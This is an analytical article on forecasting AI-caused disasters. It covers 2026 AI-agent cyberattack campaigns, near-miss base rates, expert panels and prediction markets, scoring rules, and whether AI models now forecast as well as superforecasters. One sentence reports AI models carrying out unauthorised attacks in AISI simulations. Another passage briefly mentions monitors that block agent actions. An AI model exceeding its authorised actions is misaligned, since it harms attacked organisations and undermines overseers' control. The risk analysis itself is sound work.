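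On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI agents against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not name victims or say how many incidents there had been. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had already mentioned "numerous incidents", without distinguishing attempts from successful break-ins, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In the documented campaigns, people still chose the targets.

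In one of those campaigns, a group that Microsoft links to China compromised the software supplier ConnectWise and used its access to enter customers' systems. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts, and in several cases gained privileged access less than three hours after first contact. In another campaign, a different China-based group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine.

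Stealing secrets from a foreign ministry requires intruders to stay hidden, while causing a disaster would require them to destroy something. They may well have had enough access to do damage at some of these organisations, but they had no reason to. A precursor calculation therefore has to include the chance that someone with that access would want to use it destructively. A war could raise that chance from almost nothing to near certainty within days.

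### Putting numbers on 2026

The South Korean attacks and the British and American warnings overlap. ARTEX, an open-source program that lets AI agents plan and carry out break-ins, reportedly featured in the South Korean attacks, dominated the British agency's warning and was the main example in the FBI's. If each near miss had a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, counting these three cases and the UK test as four near misses in one year gives a rate of 0.04 disasters a year and an 11% chance of a disaster within three years. Counting the three waves of attacks as one near miss and the UK test as another lowers the three-year chance to 6%.

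It is easier to make the opposite mistake and count too many near misses, such as every organisation that the ConnectWise attackers tried to enter. If each of those 2,250 attempts had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the expected number from that one campaign would be more than 22, but there were none. The broader the definition of a near miss, the lower the chance assigned to each one has to be, so a figure of 1% is meaningless until the forecaster has defined the term.

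Secrecy, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Companies hide break-ins, and the FBI and CISA have not published their cases. If the public record contained only one in ten serious precursors, the two known ones would imply 20 a year. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of a disaster within three years would be 45%. If nothing were hidden and each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 0.6%. The 2026 record rules out neither figure.

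These chances also apply only to the lowest thresholds. If a near miss has a 1% chance of becoming a $1 billion disaster, and losses follow the heavier of the two tails used earlier (k = 0.7), it has a 0.04% chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. With two such near misses a year, the chance over three years is about 0.2%.

The incidents are more informative about which safeguards are working. A volunteer who became suspicious stopped the malicious code in July, and the later break-ins did limited harm because the attackers weren't interested in destruction. Nobody designed either protection, and both could disappear without changing the incident count.

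### What could raise or lower the rate

The rate of AI disasters is the product of how much people use AI, how often a use leads to a dangerous incident, and how likely such an incident is to become a disaster. Developments in 2026 affect all three factors.

Wider use is the easiest to see. ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A search of web data found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the total is not a count of attackers, but it shows that withdrawing a program does little to stop its spread once people have downloaded it.

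As AI systems become more autonomous, defenders have less time to respond to attacks. AISI has found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. An attack that takes three hours can finish before the night shift reads the first alert. Newer systems are also not necessarily better behaved. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

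One break-in at a shared supplier such as ConnectWise can give attackers access to thousands of its customers, which is a common-mode failure. Attackers can also switch between AI models. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the person behind the South Korean attacks had used ARTEX with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI. If one company had blocked the account, the attacker could still have used the others' models.

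Defenders are using AI too. In early November the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws by then, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). South Korean banks are raising their security budgets and using AI to look for their own weaknesses. Today's attack programs are noisy and so easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

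A senior NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Another reason may be that firms are slow to adopt defences that already work. In the South Korean inspections, nearly a quarter of the firms had failed to take basic precautions despite repeated warnings from regulators.

AI could also remove some of the human errors behind past disasters. It doesn't leave a monitoring program off after an operator goes to lunch, and it can search a network for forgotten passwords every night. Human oversight is also improving in places. AISI now restricts internet access during its tests and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

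The combined effect of these forces depends mostly on the chance that an incident becomes a disaster. For illustration, two precursors a year, each with a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, imply 0.02 disasters a year. Suppose use quadruples and better defences halve the number of dangerous incidents per use, so that incidents double. If closer oversight also halves the chance that an incident becomes a disaster, the rate stays at 0.02 a year, which gives a 6% chance of a disaster over three years. If greater autonomy doubles that chance instead, the rate rises to 0.08 and the three-year chance to 21%.

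Some defences can both reduce the risk of a disaster and add to it. The FBI wants organisations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). That is a reasonable response to an attack that takes three hours. But protective relays helped to spread the 2003 blackout, and security software caused the CrowdStrike outage. If thousands of companies used the same automatic defence and it mistook normal traffic for an attack, it could disconnect them all at once.

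## What experts, markets and AI models predict

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Assuming such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035.

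Multiplying the two answers gives a rough five-year forecast of 15.5% for the experts (0.62 × 0.25) and 17.5% for the superforecasters (0.70 × 0.25).

The calculation assumes that the one-in-four figure for 2031 is conditional on an event occurring by 2050. The institute's summary states that condition for the 2035 figure but doesn't repeat it for 2031. The two figures make most sense as points on the same curve, but if the 2031 figure were unconditional, the five-year chance would be 25%. If it is conditional, the implied rate is between 3% and 4% a year, whether "by 2031" means the start or the end of that year, as it could mean either.

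A product of medians is also only a guide to what the median forecaster believes, because the published medians don't show which forecaster gave which answer. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann, Ben and Cara give 90%, 60% and 30% for an event by 2050. When asked how much of that chance falls before 2031, one answers 5%, one 25% and one 50%. The two medians, 60% and 25%, multiply to 15%. If Ann said 5%, Ben 50% and Cara 25%, their chances for the event before 2031 are 4.5%, 30% and 7.5%, and the median is 7.5%. If Ann said 25%, Ben 50% and Cara 5%, their chances are 22.5%, 30% and 1.5%, and the median is 22.5%.

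The experts' answers imply a rate of about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% from then until 2035, and 4% afterwards. The early rise would make sense if companies keep handing more work to AI. The later fall may reflect learning, because someone unsure whether the risk is high or low should lower their estimate after nine years without a disaster.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. Given this emphasis on infrastructure, the wording of the threshold matters, because an AI-caused repeat of the 2003 blackout would qualify only if excess deaths count toward it.

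### Higher odds for smaller disasters

Traders on Manifold have given much higher odds for a disaster that costs $1 billion or kills 100 people. At the end of October 2025, about 70 traders put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026, 54% by the end of 2028 and 71% by the end of 2030. In July the figures had been 34%, 53% and 71%, so only the estimate for 2026 had changed much.

These prices are more than a year old, but they can be adjusted because 2026 has nearly passed without an event that clearly qualifies. In October 2025, they implied a 75% chance of no disaster by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of none by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without a disaster, the chance of none by the end of 2030 rises to 39% (29 divided by 75), so the chance of a disaster between 2027 and 2030 is 61%. The same method gives 49% for the three years to the end of 2029.

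The LEAP forecast is far lower than Manifold's, but the two are compatible because an outage that costs $5 billion and kills nobody would pass Manifold's threshold and fall far short of LEAP's. It is harder to judge whether Manifold's 49% over three years is reasonable. The list of cyber catastrophes that Henderson and colleagues used implies about 0.7 losses above $1 billion a year. If those were the only possible disasters, AI would have to be a necessary cause of about a third of them to justify the 49%. That share is slightly above the highest one used in the earlier illustrations, and Manifold's rules also exclude attacks in which AI served only as a research assistant.

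The yearly pattern in the October prices is another reason for caution. If no disaster has happened before the year in question, the prices imply a 27% chance of one in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 24% in 2030. There is no obvious reason to think 2027 is so much more dangerous than 2028. Such differences can easily persist when a few dozen people bet play money on separate dates.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 40% chance that one would kill 1,000 people or do $200 billion of damage. The second forecast contradicts LEAP's, which was roughly 16% to 18%. LEAP's event must be at least as likely over the same period, because its thresholds are lower (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) and it also covers misuse.

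The Metaculus figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. They imply that about a third of the malfunctions passing the lower threshold would pass the higher one too. If damage followed the tail for cyber losses (k = 0.7), about 2.5% of billion-dollar malfunctions would reach $200 billion. If deaths followed the pattern for terrorism (k = 1.4), about 4% of malfunctions that killed 100 people would kill 1,000. An 80% chance of the smaller disaster would then imply a chance of about 10% or less for the larger one. The 40% forecast for the larger disaster is defensible only if AI malfunctions are far more likely to grow than the disasters on record.

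On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack targeting AI systems would cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. In that scenario, the attackers get in through AI systems and need not have used AI to plan the attack.

Some smaller markets deserve very little weight. In May 2026, 26 traders on Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance that such an incident would cause more than $100 million in damage that year. That market's criteria, which an AI wrote, define loss of control so broadly that almost any malfunction would qualify. In February 2026, six traders on Manifold gave a 73% chance that AI would be blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035.

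Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is a prediction market on how much harm an AI system will cause within three days by 2027. In December 2025 it had only three traders. Their bets implied a 36% chance of at least 100 deaths or $100 million of damage, and a 5% chance of at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The website's expected value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, nearly all of which came from the three traders' 5% estimate for the most extreme outcome.

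### Warnings without a method

People inside the industry sound more certain than the panels. Many insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). The most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios that are "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

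This is hard to use as a forecast because Curi does not give the number of insiders, a probability or a minimum size for the event. If the insiders meant at least a 50% chance within 12 months, the implied rate would be at least 69% a year, about 20 times the rate implied by LEAP. But an insider might consider a cyberattack that closed several banks for an afternoon a major event, and such an attack might fall below every threshold the panels and markets use.

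Unlike outside forecasters, the insiders have seen unreleased models and may know about attacks that companies have kept quiet. But they talk mostly to one another and have an interest in what Congress does. Curi reports that the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Insiders who give anonymous warnings also face no consequences if no disaster happens by October 2027.

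*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), by the research and advisory company Gartner, predicts such a shutdown by 2028. In one plausible example, a forecasting model on a power grid mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions to protect the rest. Gartner's proposed remedies include an override that only authorised operators can use and a full simulation of the system for testing changes before they go live.

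Gartner attaches no probability to the prediction and sets no minimum for how many people must lose service or for how long. Since 2000, 14 outages have each cut power to about 50 million people. If Gartner meant an outage on that scale, AI would have to cause nearly half of all such outages for the prediction to be more likely than not to come true between February 2026 and the end of 2028, even if every country counted. The prediction would be much more likely to come true if a brief interruption to one city's water supply were enough, but that would not be a disaster by any definition used here.

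Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the most extreme warning. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he told a lecture audience in November 2026 there was "maybe" a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. He said people might be dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. The figure is his personal judgment, and the article gives no calculation behind it. Most of the outcomes he described would pass every threshold discussed here, so his estimate is incompatible with LEAP's 16% to 18% chance of any major AI disaster by 2031.

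### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) replaces the human panel with four leading AI models. At its launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute chose the highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. Every week, each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published forecast is the median of the four.

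On 10 September, AIRO's median forecast for a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by 2030. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 on a similar question. The gap is wider for 2050, with 6% from AIRO and 2% from the experts. Forecasts for 2050 also differed between models, with 1.5% from Opus 5 and 7.5% from GPT-6 Astra.

Agreement between AIRO and LEAP is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent panels would be, because AIRO's models can find published human forecasts when they search the web. The four models also come from only two companies and probably learned from much of the same text, so they could share a mistake that taking the median would not remove.

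A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also pass AIRO's threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in cumulative harm. If the models are consistent, their forecast for reaching that threshold by 2030 should be at least 0.47%. It could be many times higher, because smaller incidents over several years could also add up to $220 billion in damage.

LEAP's experts gave about 16% for a major harm event, which kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, and 0.3% for an extreme catastrophe, which kills more than 800 million. That is roughly one extreme catastrophe for every 50 major harm events. If the deaths followed the pattern for terrorism, only about one event in ten billion would kill that many people. The experts can't have reached 0.3% by extending a curve from ordinary accidents, so they must have had another kind of event in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of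 control over very capable AI. A forecaster who estimates near-term disasters from past blackouts and explosions leaves those events out, and would need to add them separately for any threshold in the hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Both projects also estimated how the risk changes if AI improves quickly. LEAP's experts gave a 0.08% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1%, about twelve times as high, if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then. They expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be only about 50% higher with rapid progress, at $70 billion instead of $46 billion. The speed of progress seems to matter much more for unprecedented disasters than for the growth of an existing problem. AIRO tests a smaller change, in which the best AI six months later is at the upper end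 of what each model forecast. Under that condition, the forecast for catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### Eighteen risks at 10%

The Delphi study gave the most alarming figures from any large panel. In three rounds between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked experts from 37 countries to consider 24 AI risks and, for each one, divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts put the average chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks.

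The experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They gave weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. These were two of the five risks with the highest average severity. The other three were the centralisation of power (18.0%), competitive pressure between developers or states (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). Assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts lowered their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks to 12% each, but they put no risk below 5%.

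The table lists these forecasts with the others. The yearly rates assume that the risk stays constant until the deadline. The LEAP figures for 2031 are the products calculated above.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | 15.5% | 3–4% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | 2031 | 17.5% | 3–4% |
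| LEAP public | Same | End of 2050 | 35% | 2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | "Catastrophic" harm from dangerous capabilities, added up over five years | Late 2030 | 21.5% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.1% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71% | 24% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Malfunction: 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 80% | 26% |
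| Same | Malfunction: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% | 8% |
| Same | US blackout from a cyberattack on AI systems | End of 2027 | 11% | 5% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 100 deaths or $100 million within three days | 2027 | 36% | 20–40% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | AI blamed for 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% | 13% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Loss of control costing over $100 million | End of 2026 | 25% | About 45% |
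| Gartner, February 2026 | Shutdown of critical infrastructure in a G20 country | 2028 | None given | – |
| Insiders quoted by Curi, October 2026 | "Major event", undefined | April to October 2027 | None given | – |
| Christiano, quoted by Wilkins, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life | November 2027 | 20% | 22% |

Forecasters agree much more about the likely cause of a disaster than about how likely one is. LEAP, the Delphi panel and the insiders all rank cyberattacks near the top, and infrastructure errors come first in both LEAP's list and Gartner's warning. When the Delphi experts chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first, selected by 27%. The forecasters probably agree partly because they follow the same news.

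### Why the Delphi figures look so high

If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). LEAP's forecasters gave their event a roughly 16% to 18% chance by 2031, even though it required only 50 deaths and a catastrophe on the Delphi scale required more than a million.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur, and they think the risks are probably correlated. One disaster could also count under several headings. If an AI system helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the attack would count under dangerous capabilities and also under weapons and cyberattacks. If competitive pressure had led the developer to release the system too early, the same deaths would count under a third heading.

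The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how correlated the risks are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. The average for each risk is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent. In the most extreme case, the other catastrophes would happen only in futures where the most likely one also happened, and the chance of at least one would be 21.5%.

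Even that minimum is slightly above LEAP's figure, though the event LEAP forecasts involves far fewer deaths. The minimum also holds only if false information, environmental harm and weapons never become catastrophic unless dangerous capabilities do too, which is hard to believe. Correlation can explain much of the gap between 85% and LEAP's forecast, but not all of it.

The questions published by MIT FutureTech are about how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" a given risk over five years, so the losses don't have to come from one event. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cause more than that every year. A risk that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

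Cybercrime shows how easily AI-caused losses could pass $100 billion. LEAP's median expert expected that, if AI improves slowly, yearly cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would grow from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. With rapid progress, the total is about $240 billion. AI would have to account for 59% of the losses in the slow case, or 41% in the rapid case, to bring its share above $100 billion. The FBI linked only about 4% of reported losses to AI in 2025, but its figures leave out unreported crime and most losses outside the United States.

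Some of the Delphi figures may also reflect harm without deaths or financial loss. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example. LEAP's question would cover such harm only if it led to an event with enough deaths or damage.

The two panels also made different assumptions about precautions. The 21.5% figure is for a world with no new AI-specific precautions, while LEAP's forecasters could allow for any they expected. The Delphi figures for a more careful world are probably closer to LEAP's assumptions. But if all 24 risks were independent and each had only a 5% chance, the panel's minimum, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be 71%. Precautions therefore don't resolve the conflict between the two panels' forecasts unless the risks also overlap or the harm comes gradually.

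The Delphi figures may also be higher because the study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts give a risk 5% and one gives it 90%, the mean is 13.5% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, which is when the mean and median are most likely to differ.

Who answered probably matters too. Each Delphi expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who choose to spend years on a risk are likely to consider it serious. The organisers invited 826 people through the two channels where they could track responses, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that risk specialists may be less calibrated than practised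 forecasters. LEAP offers only limited support for this explanation, because its superforecasters gave a higher chance of a major harm event than its AI experts did.

How much the Delphi study conflicts with LEAP depends on how much of the harm the experts expected to come from a single event, which nobody asked them. If, for illustration, half of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks came from single events with more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, the chance of such an event would be 10.5%, which is consistent with LEAP's higher forecast of 16% to 18%. If nearly all of it came from single events, LEAP's forecast would leave almost no probability for infrastructure errors, which its own panel named among the most likely causes.

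## Can these forecasts be calibrated?

LEAP's panel and the Delphi experts answered different questions, so what happens by 2031 won't show which group made the better forecast. Even when two forecasters answer the same question about a rare disaster, it can take decades to tell clearly which one was more accurate.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) explains that a forecast's accuracy can be measured only if it defines the event clearly and gives a numerical probability. Gartner's prediction of an infrastructure shutdown and the insiders' warning of a "major event" each lack at least one of these, so neither can be scored.

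### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

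With both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can reduce the first term, which comes from chance. The second is zero only when q equals p.

A forecast's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of the event, plus the squared difference between the forecast and p. For a rare event, that squared difference is tiny if the forecast is also low. If the true chance is 1%, an accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.0099. A forecast of 5% adds 0.0016 to that, and a forecast of 0% adds just 0.0001. The Brier score therefore barely separates an accurate forecaster from one who rules out disasters altogether. The logarithmic score gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the disaster happens, but until then that forecast has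 the best possible score.

Rare events also make scores look good. In forecasting tournaments, superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, and regular forecasters' combined forecasts had a score of 0.195 (*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, 2024). If 1% of the events in a set happen, someone who gives every event a 1% chance will average 0.0099 without knowing anything about which ones will happen. Scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, or equally hard ones.

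### Fifty-six quiet years

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The table shows how each would score.

| | Says 1% | Says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no disaster | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score, disaster | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic score, no disaster | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Logarithmic score, disaster | 4.61 | 3.00 |

The first forecaster gave a quiet year a 99% chance and the second gave it 95%, so each quiet year favours the first by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042 to one. These ratios multiply, so it takes about 56 quiet years to favour the first forecaster by ten to one (1.042ⁿ = 10). A single disaster favours the second by five to one (0.05/0.01), which cancels out 39 quiet years.

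Even if the first forecaster is exactly right, there is a 43% chance of a disaster within those 56 years. The five years that matter for a near-term forecast would provide very weak evidence. Five years without a disaster would favour the first forecaster by only 1.23 to one, and there is a 77% chance of seeing no disaster in that time even if the second forecaster is right.

Dividing the world into countries doesn't help test the forecasts. Twenty countries supply 20 results a year instead of one, but the chance of a disaster in each is about a twentieth as large, so a year with no disasters anywhere provides the same evidence as a single worldwide result. Getting more evidence requires forecasting a broader kind of event or lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster.

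High forecasts are much easier to test than low ones. Metaculus's forecasters gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032. If none happens, that single result will support a rival forecast of 20% over theirs by four to one.

### What the track records show

The most relevant record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

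Two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The same weakness would affect a test on AI disasters, because a program that always predicts "no disaster" would have an excellent record until the first disaster. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes the general problem of choosing long-range questions that are neither impossibly hard nor so easy that anyone can look skilled.

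The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one person's warning. It was also slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but not more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but the experts did better on AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 60 times the real amount.

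The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk, so accuracy could not be used to decide whose views on larger dangers to trust. The next questions resolve in 2030. One of them asks about health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people, so it will test forecasts of harm rather than technology.

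The Metaculus question about an AI cyberattack on infrastructure before 2025 is closer to the subject, but it is only one question. dschwarz and will_aldred opened it in May 2023, and 84 people made forecasts. The disaster did not happen, which favours the community's forecast of 1% over a forecast of 10% by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to one. It would take 25 independent questions like this, all with the answer no, to favour 1% over 10% by ten to one.

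### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating harm?

Forecasters have mostly kept underestimating AI progress since the tournament. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

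These errors are more correlated than they look. Todd blames many of his own on misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. A forecaster who got that wrong would miss on dozens of benchmarks, so a long list of misses may come from only one or two mistakes.

Some forecasts were fairly accurate or overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for several benchmarks were close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on which AI scored 82% against a median forecast of 62%. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described superintelligence arriving within about three years, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

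A forecaster who misjudges what AI can do may also misjudge the risk of deliberate harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has those abilities. The overall estimate is then 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%. If AI already has them, the estimate should be 1.5%, nearly three times as high.

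Accidents depend more on how widely organisations use AI, which forecasters have predicted more accurately. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far. The case for raising a forecast is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for control-room errors.

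Even for cyberattacks, a forecaster can't simply triple every published number. LEAP's panel answered in May and June 2026, after many of the surprises Todd describes, and may already have allowed for them. Better AI also helps defenders, so forecasters who underestimate its abilities don't always underestimate the damage.

### AI forecasters catch up with superforecasters

AIRO relies on AI models to forecast disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies this partly by the models' results on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the models. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were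 statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The p-value for the accuracy gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. This is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

According to the economics writer Tim Harford in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), a perfect forecaster would score 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% would score 50. Superforecasters typically score 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happens and a 31.1% chance to every event that doesn't. This description implies that the index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score.

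The formula shows that the index reveals little about how well someone forecasts rare disasters. On a test made up entirely of events with a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% every time would score 90.0 on average, and one who says 5% would score 89.3. The fivefold error lowers the score by less than one point, even when every question is about a rare event. On a test with a normal mix of questions, the difference would be too small to notice.

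Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, raises other objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone, while the AI systems answer new questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Many questions are also about things with plenty of data, such as share prices and temperatures. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters gave luck as a reason to expect AI to beat the benchmark soon, since one system will eventually pass by chance if enough take the test.

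Copying market prices is a more serious problem for disaster forecasts. On questions that came with prediction-market prices, the answers of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that clearly beat the prices they were given. The superforecasters' median didn't either. A system can forecast interest rates well by copying a large market, but the markets on AI disasters sometimes have only three traders.

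Metaculus's competition gives more recent evidence, and its human forecasters are up to date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a gap far too small to be significant. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Together, the two competitions are strong evidence that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal on ordinary questions. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks it is close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

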